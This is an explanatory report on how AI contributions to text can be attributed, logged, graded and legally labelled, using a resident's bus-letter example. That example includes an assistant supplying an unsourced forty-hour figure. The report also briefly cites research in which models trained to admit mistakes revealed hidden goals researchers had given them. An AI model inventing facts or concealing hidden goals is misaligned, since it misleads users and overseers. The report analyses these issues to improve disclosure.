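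Long texts are harder still. If the assistant rewrites the whole letter without the bus report, the new letter may not mention London, which leaves no date to compare. Chuang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the text fixed and recalculating the probability of each sentence. But their method keeps the earlier sentences in place, which can hide an indirect influence. The sentence about former car users came from the report and may have prompted the London example. With that sentence still in the letter, removing the report could make little difference to the probability of the London sentence.

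The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of labels. If each label had a five-in-six chance of being right, independently of the others, all five labels in the resident's letter would be right only 40% of the time. For a report with 20 claims, the figure would be under 3%.

### Paraphrased, invented and lightly edited text

None of these methods trains a model to label its text as "paraphrased", "invented" or "lightly edited". Each label would need its own test to produce the training examples.

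Calling an answer "paraphrased" means that it depended on a source and restates it in different words. To make training examples, a developer could write documents about fictional towns, so that the model could not already know the facts, and have it answer questions from them. An answer would be a reliable example of paraphrase if the model could not give it without the document, and if it kept the document's meaning but shared few of its words. A model trained on such examples might still mislabel the London sentence.

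"Invented" is harder because the removal test gives the same result for invention and recall. By CREDIT's definition, "RELIED ON: none" would probably be accurate for the forty-hour figure, but Zhou and colleagues warn that users may take that line as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge.

Separating the two requires evidence from outside the conversation. One approach is to train models on questions with known answers. *Split Personality Training* describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden goals that researchers had given them. But a false answer may be a common misconception repeated from the training data rather than something the model invented. A label such as "no source found" would be easier to teach accurately, because a developer could check it with a search.

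To check the label "lightly edited", a developer can compare the resident's draft with the model's version using a diff, since removing the draft would leave the model nothing to edit. A developer could have a model edit many texts and describe its changes, then replace each description with one based on the diff, much as CREDIT replaces the last line. Someone would still have to label the edits that change the meaning.

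## Records kept while a text is written

An editor or platform makes a provenance record while a text is being written, logging each insertion, accepted suggestion and change, along with who or what made it. The record can therefore show what happened between two drafts, while a diff shows only how they differ.

Suppose the resident asks the assistant for one more argument, and the editor logs what happens to the new sentence.

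| Time | Event | Sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The assistant drafts a sentence and the resident inserts it | Free transfers between the trial routes would encourage more people to use the service. |
| 14:06 | The resident rewrites it | My neighbours would take the bus if changing routes didn't cost them a second fare. |
| 14:09 | The assistant polishes it | My neighbours would take the bus if changing routes did not require a second fare. |

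The council official receives only the last version. It shares three words with the assistant's draft ("would", "the" and "routes"), so even someone with both sentences could hardly prove from the wording that one led to the other. A diff of the last two versions shows three replaced words and makes the rest look like the resident's own work. The log also shows that the assistant proposed the argument and the resident turned it into a remark about neighbours, but it can't show whether the resident had already been thinking about fares.

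### What writing tools record

Most readers will see a summary of a log rather than the log itself, and the summary depends on rules for labelling each event. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes a research prototype that places a text editor beside GPT-4. HaLLMark stores every prompt and reply, separates requests for new text from requests for edits, and shows them on a timeline with the writer's own activity. When a writer pastes part of a reply into the document, the tool highlights it as AI-written and links it to the prompt. If the writer rewords some of it, the tool removes the highlight from those words and counts them as the writer's.

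Under these rules, the free-transfer sentence would be 100% AI-written at 14:02 and 0% at 14:06. If the resident then pasted in the polished version, all 15 words would count as AI-written again, although the assistant had changed only three. The resident could correct the label by hand or mark the sentence as "AI-influenced", a label that HaLLMark never applies automatically. Hoque and colleagues tried to detect AI influence with software but found the methods too unreliable to include.

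In a test of HaLLMark, 13 published creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another in a plain editor with a chatbot. On average, 3.48% of the text was AI-written in HaLLMark, compared with 13.66% in the plain editor. But the writers sent about as many prompts in both, and one said that HaLLMark's display "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". Some of the difference may therefore come from rewording AI text, which lowers the percentage without removing the AI's ideas.

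Hoque and colleagues cite an Authors Guild guideline that caps AI-generated text at 5% but doesn't explain how to measure it. The average story written with HaLLMark would have met that limit, while the average story written in the plain editor would have exceeded it.

The writers rated HaLLMark much more helpful than the plain editor for explaining their AI use to others (6.31 against 3.14 out of 7). One would have shared the timeline but not the percentages, because they feared readers would reduce the work to a single number. Hoque and colleagues published the code, but they built HaLLMark to study writers' needs, not for everyday use.

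Grammarly Authorship is a commercial tool with which students have generated more than 5 million reports, according to its owner, Superhuman (2026). The tool works in Google Docs, Microsoft Word and the company's own editor, docs. In March 2026 Superhuman turned it on by default in docs, where it can also record which of the company's AI agents a writer used, such as a proofreader or a citation finder.

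According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, the Authorship tool records typing and, with the writer's permission, reads the text most recently copied to the clipboard. It can then determine whether a pasted passage came from a source such as ChatGPT or Wikipedia. Its report colours the text by source, shows how long the writing took, and includes a replay of all the typing and editing.

Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a hands-on test. The tool's report on a real article classified 92% of the text as typed, 3% as typed and then corrected for spelling and grammar, 2% as copied from a news story and 3% as unknown. The unknown part was an opening sentence the writer had brought in from another editor. The tool also correctly traced a pasted essay to ChatGPT.

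It did worse with an essay that Google's Gemini generated inside Google Docs, which it reported as 100% unknown. After Grammarly's own "Humanize" feature rewrote that essay, the report's headline was "75% Typed by a Human". The small print correctly listed 0% as typed and 75% as rephrased by Grammarly's AI, so the headline had counted AI rephrasing as human typing.

Grammarly fixed the category within weeks. According to Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025), Grammarly now labels such text "AI-Generated or Rephrased with AI", but still counts text corrected by its spelling and grammar checker as typed by a human. The label on the resident's polished sentence could therefore depend on which Grammarly feature changed the three words. In December 2025, text that Gemini generated inside the document was still labeled as unknown.

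### Attribution in code

Programmers already keep detailed histories with Git, a system that saves each set of changes as a "commit". Git's "blame" command shows who last changed each line. But as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change.

The simplest record is a trailer, a line at the end of a commit's description such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". It applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the AI wrote, and a programmer can delete it. Git AI, an add-on for Git, records which lines an AI wrote, and its version of Git's "blame" command shows the coding agent's name beside each one. It supports 12 agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot.

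In January 2026 the company behind the AI code editor Cursor proposed *Agent Trace* (2026), a specification for such records that any coding tool could adopt. According to Morph's explainer, also titled *Agent Trace*, each record links a range of lines to the conversation that produced them, identifies the model, and labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The record also includes a hash, a short code that software calculates from the content. A program can use the hash to recognize the same lines after someone moves them to another file, but rewriting the lines would change it.

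"Mixed" would be the right label for the free-transfer sentence, but it wouldn't show whether the AI had supplied the argument or only replaced three words. A reader would have to follow the link to the conversation to find out. Cursor also has a dashboard that calculates the AI's share of committed lines. According to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*, the dashboard is separate from Agent Trace and works only within Cursor.

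Agent Trace is still at an early stage. The January specification, version 0.1.0, is a request for comments. In April, Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, rated it "Assess" and reported early interest from teams that need to trace changes made by AI.

### Signed records and watermarks

A log helps the council official only if it arrives with the letter and the official has some assurance that nobody has altered it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for this. Software that follows the standard creates a signed record, called a manifest, and either embeds it in the file or stores it elsewhere. The manifest includes a hash of the content, so a program can detect any later change.

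C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how a manifest describes AI involvement:

- Actions are events such as creating, opening or editing a file, usually with the time and the software.
- Ingredients are the materials that went into the file, such as an earlier version, an inserted picture or a prompt.
- Digital source types classify where content came from, with separate values for content that a model generated, content that AI modified, and human edits.

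The record for the free-transfer sentence could begin with a "created" action for the assistant's draft, classified as AI-generated. Two "edited" actions would follow, one for the resident's rewrite, classified as human edits, and one for the polish, classified as AI modification. Each later version would list the previous one as an ingredient, so the official could follow the sequence.

A manifest can also show where in a document a change occurred. In one of C2PA's examples, the manifest of a PDF records that an AI writing assistant generated paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section. A separate disclosure entry can name the model and state the level of human oversight, such as "prompt_guided".

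The standard can therefore carry a detailed graded disclosure, but it doesn't require one. Software may leave out the location of a change, and the only mandatory field in the disclosure entry is the type of model. A manifest could be valid even if it showed only that an AI edited some part of the file. Validation under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, confirms that the statements belong to the file and that nobody has tampered with them, but not that they are true.

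Support for text is recent. C2PA (2026) announced in February that version 2.3 of the standard covers plain text documents. It reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard, but gives no separate figure for text. According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 puts the manifest in the HTML code of web pages, in a comment or header in structured files such as source code, and in a string of invisible characters in ordinary text.

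The invisible characters can survive copying and pasting, but according to docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the standard reserves this method for cases where no other would work. If the resident pasted the letter into an email and changed a word, the manifest might survive, but its hash would no longer match the text.

Other software can remove a manifest by accident. A developer's blog post, *【C2PA】ffmpegで変換して署名する* (mohhh-ok, 2025), reports that most tools did not support C2PA in October 2025. The video converter ffmpeg, for example, seemed to discard manifests as unknown metadata. A website that converts uploaded files could lose the record in the same way.

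A watermark is part of the wording, so converting the file doesn't remove it. But the resident's rewrite would erase any watermark in the assistant's draft of the free-transfer sentence. Even if the watermark survived, it would not show how much the AI had contributed. A watermark would be more useful if the assistant had written a full page and a website had then removed the metadata, because the watermark might be the only evidence left.

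### Gaps in the record and the cost of closing them

A log covers only what passes through the software that keeps it. In Google Docs, Authorship cannot identify the source of text pasted from a desktop program or a private browsing window. It also stores its data separately on each device, so if the resident started the letter on a laptop and continued it on another computer, the second computer's report would label the earlier text as unknown.

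Readers may not know how to interpret the "unknown" label. Plagiarism Today's first review recommended treating all unknown text as suspicious, but its second concluded that such text "doesn't prove anything either way". The second view is fairer, because the reviewer's own opening sentence was labeled unknown.

Retyping is harder to deal with because the report looks normal. Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship*, a review updated in April 2026, points out that a student can generate an essay elsewhere and type it into the document. The log then accurately records a long period of typing, which a teacher could mistake for evidence of composing. The tool's AI detector might still flag the essay, but such detectors are sometimes wrong. Keystroke patterns might help, since people may pause and correct themselves differently when composing than when copying. *Test Security in Remote Testing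 Age* (2024) reports that researchers could reliably tell the two apart, but the study it cites was still in preparation.

An editor's log can miss ideas that came from an AI. If the resident had used a phone to read the AI's suggestion about free transfers and then typed the sentence in their own words, the log would record only the typing.

Closing these gaps requires collecting more data about the writer. Authorship already collects text that the writer later deletes, the names of websites that pasted text came from, and prompts to generative AI. If the resident typed an angry sentence about a councillor and then deleted it, anyone who received the full report could watch both steps in the replay. Grammarly lets writers leave out the replay, but recipients then lose the best evidence for checking the report's percentages. The data stays on the writer's device until they open a report,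 and the company keeps shared reports for up to 12 months unless the writer deletes them sooner.

C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and advises software makers to get the author's consent before including a prompt in a manifest. Hoque and colleagues designed HaLLMark to give writers more control, but they worry that publishers could use a tool like it to monitor writers. Tech & Learning's reviewer would recommend Authorship to students but not require it, partly because someone who pastes in notes from their own emails could appear to have cheated.

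### Memory and structured statements

Writers who keep no log have to rely on memory when they disclose their AI use. Zindulka and colleagues estimated how often participants in their experiment correctly recalled, a week later, whether they had used a chatbot for an idea and for the sentence about it.

| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Idea's source recalled correctly | Confidence about the idea's source (0–100) | Sentence's source recalled correctly |
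|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

The free-transfer sentence was an AI idea in the resident's own words, the combination that participants remembered worst. They answered correctly 37.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers, and usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. Their confidence didn't indicate whether they were right, since it was less than one point higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Participants had to remember 40 short items, and the resident might find a single letter easier to remember. A researcher disclosing AI use after months of work on a paper might find remembering harder.

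A structured form can prompt people to remember more about how they used AI. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) tested DAISY, an online form for academic papers. A paper's author rates the AI's involvement in six activities, such as brainstorming, coding and drafting, as none, low, medium or high. The author also records the tools used, the data shared with them and how people checked the results. DAISY then generates a disclosure statement that the author can edit.

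Thirty-one researchers wrote a disclosure statement for one of their own papers without help, then produced another with DAISY. The average length rose from 260 to 388 characters, and the average number of completeness criteria met rose from 1.9 to 4.4 out of six. With DAISY, 74% of the statements described the extent of AI use, up from 13%, and 81% identified where in the paper the AI had contributed, up from 16%. Everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

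Ahmetoglu and colleagues measured the completeness of the statements but not their accuracy. In an unaided statement, one participant mentioned only grammar edits with GPT-4o and declared that the authors had written all the content. With DAISY, the same participant reported using ChatGPT 5.2 to draft or rewrite some text and to generate or revise several figures or tables. The form seems to have prompted the participant to report uses that the first statement omitted.

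Some of the academics who helped design DAISY suggested logging AI use as it happens and generating a draft statement from the log. Others doubted that numbers could capture intellectual work, and one wanted disclosure to remain a "trust space". A form that software partly fills in from a log might satisfy both groups. The log could supply the tools, dates and affected passages, and the writer could add ideas that came from conversations outside the editor.

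## Scales of AI involvement and the legal line between editing and generating

DAISY collects a separate rating for each activity, from brainstorming to drafting. Many other schemes use one grade for a whole text, page or recording, which a person can assign quickly and software can read easily. Publishers and web developers can now choose from several such scales, and the same text can get quite different grades on them.

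### The scales on offer

In January 2026, Weekly (2026) proposed a scale for HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display a web page. A page's author would attach an "ai-disclosure" label to any part of the page, so a news site could label a human-written article and an AI-written sidebar separately. Search Engine Journal's *Why Proposal To Label Sections Of AI Generated Content Is Controvesial* gives the definitions in that first proposal:

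- "none": no AI involvement
- "ai-assisted": a person wrote the text and AI edited or refined it
- "ai-generated": AI wrote the text, with a person prompting it, reviewing it or both
- "autonomous": AI wrote the text without human oversight

An author who labels a whole page can also choose "mixed". W3C, which develops web standards, hosts a group that has taken up the proposal, but hosting the group does not imply endorsement (*AI Content Disclosure Community Group*).

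*AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2026) proposed a similar scale for headers, the lines that a server sends with a web page. Its grades are "none", "ai-modified" (mainly human work that AI helped with or changed), "ai-originated" (AI wrote the core, and people then reviewed, edited or guided it) and "machine-generated" (people did little or nothing). The header covers everything in the server's response, so it can't show which part of a page AI wrote. It is voluntary, and readers can't infer anything from a missing header. Abaris wrote the proposal as an individual, in the format of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. *AI-Disclosure Header*, a plain-text copy of the January version, lists that version's expiry date as 3 August 2026.

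The most detailed scale comes from an add-on for Drupal, a program for running websites. Drupal's *Grades* lists nine grades, from "Human only" to "AI deep fake". According to Drupal's *ai_disclosure* plan, an AI tool can suggest a grade for an editor to accept or dismiss, and an automated system with no editor can set one directly.

Writers have simpler scales. An informal one has five levels, the first of which is no AI. At the second level, AI makes mechanical corrections, and at the third it exchanges ideas and drafts with the writer. At the fourth, AI drafts most of the text and a person edits it, and at the fifth, AI writes everything from a short prompt. *TAS-5* (Poynton and Rahnama, 2025) proposes five levels for all media, including software code and academic references. STM, an association of scholarly publishers, has drafted a classification for academic manuscripts.

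The music industry's proposal has only two labels. Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026) reports that a group of recording organizations wants recordings created mainly by generative AI to be labeled "AI-Generated" and those that remain substantially human to be labeled "AI-Assisted". The labels don't cover lyrics or compositions, so a band could apparently record a song with AI-written lyrics and need neither label. As of July 2026, no major streaming service had announced plans to use them.

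The table also includes the European Union's labelling icons, in the three variants that the Drupal module uses.

| Scale | Grades, lowest first | Who declares | Unit | What raises the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML label | none, ai-assisted, ai-generated, autonomous | The page's author | Any part of a page, or all of it | AI writes instead of editing, then nobody oversees it |
| IETF header | none, ai-modified, ai-originated, machine-generated | The web server | One whole server response | AI writes the core, then people hardly intervene |
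| EU icons | A plain AI icon, "modified", "generated" | The publisher | A published text or media item | AI creates content instead of changing it |
| Drupal module | Nine grades | A site editor or an automated system | A page or media file | A different task, a larger role for AI, or a deepfake |
| Writers' scale | Five levels | The writer | A whole work | AI takes over more of the drafting and decisions |
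| Music labels | AI-Assisted, AI-Generated | Probably creators, rights owners or distributors | A sound recording | AI creates most of the recording |

### One ladder for three questions

Most of these scales combine how much of the text AI produced, what kind of work it did, and how carefully a person reviewed the result. These can vary independently. For example, AI could write a 2,000-word report that an expert checks line by line, or reword a two-line notice that nobody reads before it goes online. The report contains far more AI text, but an error such as a wrong date is more likely to be missed in the notice.

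The HTML proposal's scale uses two different criteria. The step from "ai-assisted" to "ai-generated" depends on who wrote the text, while the step to "autonomous" depends on whether anyone oversaw it. If an AI reworded a notice and nobody checked the new wording, the label would still be "ai-assisted" because a person wrote the original, and readers would not learn from it that the check was missing.

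The IETF header has a separate field for naming a reviewer, which is a good idea. But its grades also depend on review, so a server could label a text "machine-generated" and also name an editorial team that reviewed it. The lowest grades also overlap. "None" covers text that AI did not create or substantively modify, which seems to include text with a few corrected commas, but the definition of "ai-modified" lists AI grammar checking as an example.

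The problem is easiest to see in the Drupal module, which gives each grade a severity number and an EU icon.

| Severity | Grade | EU icon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human only | None |
| 10 | Metadata picked by AI | None |
| 20 | Rated or scored by AI | AI |
| 30 | AI translated | Modified |
| 40 | AI summarized | Generated |
| 50 | Partly AI assisted | Modified |
| 60 | AI assisted (human led) | Modified |
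| 70 | Autonomously AI generated | Generated |
| 80 | AI deep fake | Generated |

A translated article ranks below one in which AI changed a single paragraph, even though AI chooses every word of a translation. The icons also follow a different order from the severities. A summary, with a severity of 40, has the stronger-sounding "generated" icon, while the two grades above it have "modified".

This matters because the module lets automated tools raise a page's grade but never lower it, so that a later tool can't hide what an earlier one disclosed. If one tool grades a page "AI summarized" and another raises it to "Partly AI assisted", the icon changes from "generated" to "modified", which makes AI's role look smaller even though the grade went up.

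Asking the questions separately would avoid most of these contradictions. Feng and colleagues did this when they graded mathematical results for autonomy and novelty on different scales. In Drupal, each grade used to specify whether human review could exempt the content from labelling. Drupal's developers have since separated that question from the grades. Editors now record whether the content is text or a deepfake, and assess separately whether the law requires a label.

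### The bus letter on three scales

The resident's five sentences show how much the choice of scale matters. The table grades each sentence as if the resident had checked it and published it on its own, although the header and the Drupal module normally apply to a whole page.

| Sentence | HTML label, January definitions | IETF header | Drupal module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quoted passenger figure | No good fit | ai-modified | No good fit |
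| 2. Paraphrase about former drivers | ai-generated | ai-modified | AI summarized (40) |
| 3. London date | ai-generated | ai-originated | Autonomously AI generated (70) |
| 4. Forty hours | ai-generated | ai-originated | Autonomously AI generated (70) |
| 5. Resident's recommendation, two words changed | ai-assisted | ai-modified | Partly AI assisted (50) |

The first two scales grade the paraphrase differently. The assistant wrote the sentence, so it fits the HTML definition of "ai-generated". Abaris classifies "highlights or summaries of human-written text" as "ai-modified", which puts the paraphrase in the same grade as the resident's lightly edited recommendation.

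Weekly described the HTML grades as aligned with the header, but an example in the HTML proposal shows the same disagreement. It labels an AI summary of a newspaper's budget investigation "ai-generated", while the summary would be "ai-modified" under the header's definition. A search engine that treated the two vocabularies as equivalent would receive conflicting labels for the same summary.

The Drupal module ranks the resident's own recommendation, with two words changed, above the assistant's paraphrase. It has no lower grade for a grammar correction or a changed word, because "Partly AI assisted" covers any text that AI partly wrote or changed.

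None of the scales fits the quotation well except perhaps the header, where it can count as a highlight from a human-written report. On the HTML scale, "none" would hide that the assistant chose the quotation, while "ai-generated" would credit the assistant with the city's words.

All three scales give the same grade to the London date, a true fact the model had learned, and the forty-hour figure, which has no source. The resident most needs a warning about the figure, and none of the scales provides one. They measure how much AI was involved, and even a perfect grade wouldn't show which facts need checking.

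Grading the whole letter is no easier. On the five-level scale for writers, the letter could be level three because the resident began with a draft and a purpose, or level four because the assistant wrote most of the sentences. The HTML label "mixed" is accurate, but the council official learns from it only that the parts differ.

### A new meaning for "ai-assisted"

By September 2026 the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group had prepared a proposed final report, *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*. It treats "ai-assisted" as an assertion that a human reviewed the content. The January definition covered only who wrote the text and what AI did to it. Only the definitions of the two higher grades mentioned review or oversight.

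The change probably reflects European law, which the report discusses just beforehand and which exempts some reviewed text from labelling. It makes the label more useful to a publisher who wants to claim that exemption, but less accurate for text that AI edits automatically. If a website used AI to correct the grammar of its visitors' comments without anyone reading the results, the comments would be "ai-assisted" under the January definition. Under the new one, that label would wrongly imply that someone had reviewed the comments, while "ai-generated" would wrongly imply that AI had written them.

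It also makes old and new labels hard to compare. An author who labelled a page in February was claiming nothing about review, but a reader who knows only the new definition would think otherwise. The report doesn't make the labels part of the HTML standard or establish that any browser supports them, so few pages are likely to be affected yet. It adds optional fields for the model, its provider and the address of the prompt, which describe the AI's role without a grade.

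Some web developers doubt that the labels are worth adding. Search Engine Journal quotes a commenter who thought the proposal mainly served "formal or regulatory requirements", with no clear benefit for the web as a whole. Weekly had cited the EU's new rules as one reason for the proposal.

### What providers must mark

Those rules are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The article gives different duties to providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and deployers, who use the systems professionally. Providers must ensure that software can recognize generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video as the work of an AI system. They must put a machine-readable mark in the output and provide a way to detect it.

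The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how to distinguish editing from generating. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

The duty to mark does not apply to AI that assists with "standard editing", meaning the preparation of existing content for publication, or to AI that does not substantially alter the material a user supplies or its meaning. Editing is no longer exempt if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The table pairs some of the Commission's examples of exempt and non-exempt uses.

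| Material | No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Correcting grammar and spelling, with minor polishing of style | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| A whole text | Translating it | Summarizing it |
| Photograph | Removing red-eye | Replacing a face |
| Speech | Reducing background noise | Imitating a specific person's voice |

A translation that replaces every word of an article can still be exempt, and inserting a single "not" could require a mark, so the test is harder to automate than a word count. The Commission describes substantial alteration as a question for case-by-case assessment.

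The test is unclear about whether a change to style alone requires a mark. Under the general rule, a material change to style is enough, but the example of rewriting combines changes to style, structure and meaning. If the resident asked for a friendlier letter and the assistant kept every claim and its order, requiring a mark and not requiring one would both be defensible. "Minor stylistic polishing" is exempt, but the Commission doesn't specify how many sentences can be polished before the change stops being minor.

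An assistant that can both correct grammar and write from scratch is exempt only when it lightly edits a text. Its provider must either judge whether each output qualifies or mark the lightly edited ones too. The exemption still allows providers to mark exempt outputs, so marking everything may be simpler. Readers would then have even less reason to take a mark as proof that AI wrote the text.

If the five sentences were judged separately, the resident's recommendation would probably be exempt as a minor alteration, while the paraphrase, the London sentence and the forty-hour figure would need a mark. The quotation might not need one, since output that only reproduces existing content is outside the duty to mark. But the assistant returned all five in one answer, and text that mixes human and AI material counts as synthetic. The provider could comply with a single mark for the whole answer.

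The duty requires no more detail than that. Detection tools must give people a readable result indicating whether AI generated or manipulated the content. Providers may use detailed provenance records such as C2PA's, but they don't have to keep a history of who changed what. The Commission also advises against processing information about the creator in order to mark content, so the mark could hardly show that the recommendation was the resident's own.

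Outputs that need no mark include single words, image captions, and the reasoning an AI agent produces before its final answer. Source code and the comments that form part of it are also exempt, so tools that record which lines of a program AI wrote remain voluntary under this rule.

### What publishers must label

Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. These matters include politics, public services, health, the environment, and economic or scientific developments that could be publicly debated. People must be able to notice the label without special tools, so a machine-readable mark is not enough.

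The resident's letter is outside this duty because the resident is using the assistant for a personal purpose and so isn't a deployer, and because private correspondence doesn't count as published text. If the local newspaper ran an article about the council's decision on the buses with an AI summary above it, the summary would need a label unless a person reviewed it. The Commission gives almost the same example, a summary of an article about a town council's decision.

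| Needs a label unless a person reviews it | Outside the duty |
|---|---|
| A weather institute's AI-written storm warning | An AI-written fantasy novel |
| A listed company's report to investors, with AI-altered text | A consultant's AI-altered advice to a client |
| An article on diets and disease, with parts that AI altered | A chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see |

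The exemption for reviewed text requires that people have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and that a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects reviewers to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spellcheck, an automated review or a quick approval doesn't qualify. The W3C group points out that Article 50 doesn't specify how competent a reviewer must be, so the requirement to know the subject comes from the Commission's interpretation.

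If a colleague has AI rewrite the bus summary to fit a smaller space after the newspaper's editor has checked it, the exemption no longer applies. The newspaper would need to review the summary again or label it. It should also make the contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find.

As a result, the label doesn't indicate how much AI contributed. A newspaper may publish an entirely AI-written article without a label if an editor has properly checked it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. But a two-sentence AI summary above a human-written article needs a label if nobody has checked the summary.

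This is a reasonable rule for reducing deception and misinformation, which are among the Act's aims, because careful fact-checking protects readers better than a note that AI was involved, and the publisher is accountable for mistakes. But it works poorly for readers who want to know whose work they are reading, since an unlabelled article could be written entirely by a person, or written entirely by AI and then reviewed.

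Providers don't have to mark AI translations, but publishers probably have to label some of them. The Commission's examples of text that qualifies for the publishers' exemption include a human-reviewed AI translation, which would be unnecessary if translations never needed a label. A news site that publishes unreviewed machine translations of political articles should therefore probably label them. The Drupal module also treats translation as a use of AI that may require a label.

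### The Code of Practice, icons and deadlines

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice with practical steps for meeting both duties. Companies that follow a code the Commission judges adequate have a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. Other companies must show that their own methods work, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures, and can expect more requests for information.

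The Code's first draft came closer to graded disclosure than Article 50 does. According to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*, the draft separated fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content and proposed a common icon for both. It also anticipated an interactive icon that could give readers more information about particular elements. Such an icon could show the council official which sentences the assistant had written, but only if someone had recorded this while preparing the letter.

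The Drupal module displays the icon and a sentence for each grade on a website, and can add a description of how AI was used. For the newspaper's article, that description might read "AI wrote the summary; a reporter wrote the rest", which is clearer than any of the nine grades.

A site can have complete disclosure records and still fail to give readers the label that the law requires. *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Labels in Drupal* (Joseph, 2026) describes a test in which a page template omitted the field for a Drupal module's standard label. The visible label disappeared, but the machine-readable information stayed in the page. Adding the module's compact label to the template fixed the problem. The module was in its second beta version at the end of October.

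Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirements. Publishers don't need to label text they published before August. But if a newspaper generated an article in July and published it in September without a qualifying review, the article needs a label.

Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Websites that only host other people's content have no labelling duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to preserve providers' marks.

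### Copyright registration and self-published books

Two American rules set the threshold elsewhere because they serve different purposes. The US Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance told applicants to disclose AI-generated material in a work submitted for registration if it is more than "de minimis" (too small to matter). They must describe what the human author contributed and exclude the AI-generated material from their claim.

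The US Copyright Office asks which parts of a work a person created, since US copyright protects only human authorship. An editor's review can exempt an AI-written article from the European label, but checking its facts would not make the editor its author. A publisher could therefore lawfully omit the label in Europe and still have to disclose that AI wrote the same text when registering it in the United States.

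Amazon's rules for self-published books, introduced in September 2023, distinguish AI-generated from AI-assisted content. Authors must tell Amazon about text, images or translations that an AI tool created, even if they edited them substantially afterwards. They don't have to report AI assistance, which includes using AI to refine or check their own writing, or to brainstorm ideas that they then write up themselves. The European marking duty, by contrast, exempts translation.

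Amazon's distinction depends heavily on who wrote the first version. The assistant drafted the resident's sentence about free bus transfers, and the resident then replaced nearly all its words. Under Amazon's rule, the result could count as AI-generated text with substantial edits, or as an AI idea that the resident wrote up.

All these requirements apply to the people and companies that provide AI systems, publish text or register works, and none requires an assistant to grade its own answers. When the resident asks for a stronger letter, Article 50 requires the provider to make clear that the resident is dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and to mark the output. It does not require the provider to make the assistant reveal that it took one sentence from the bus report and had no source for another.

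## What readers understand from a graded label

Suppose the resident adds a note to the letter saying it is "AI-assisted". The council official understands the note if they can tell from it what the assistant did. This is separate from whether they trust or like the letter. They might think less of it while knowing exactly which sentences the assistant wrote, or accept it because they mistakenly believe the assistant only fixed the spelling.

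To test understanding, researchers need a text for which they already know what the AI contributed. They show readers the text and its label, ask what the AI contributed, and check their answers. Another group should answer without seeing the label, because some people can guess from the writing alone. Much of the research on AI labels has measured something easier, such as how credible the labelled text seems. If two labels produce different credibility ratings, readers must have noticed a difference between them, but they may have misunderstood both.

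### What people take the words to mean

In 2023, Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested how people in the United States, Mexico and Brazil understood terms for labelling content. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, participants closely linked "AI manipulated" with content made using AI. They linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" alone with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. People can therefore tell from a term like "AI manipulated" that AI was involved, but these results don't show how much of the content they think AI produced.

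Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, studied what readers assume about how much the AI contributed. Their two experiments had 4,976 American and British participants. In the second, some participants received a definition of "AI-generated" before judging headlines with that label, and others received no definition.

| Definition | What AI did, by that definition | Did the label make readers more sceptical? |
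|---|---|---|
| None | Left open | Yes |
| Weak | Improved the clarity of the text and adapted its style | No |
| Medium | Wrote a first draft of the article | No |
| Strong | Chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Yes |

Readers given no definition of the label reacted like those given the strong definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything, with no human supervision. That would have been wrong for the headlines in their first experiment, because ChatGPT wrote the AI headlines from the full text of existing news articles, and in one condition the researchers also labelled some human-written headlines. Scepticism is only indirect evidence of what readers think a label means, but this pattern is hard to explain if they had a light edit in mind.

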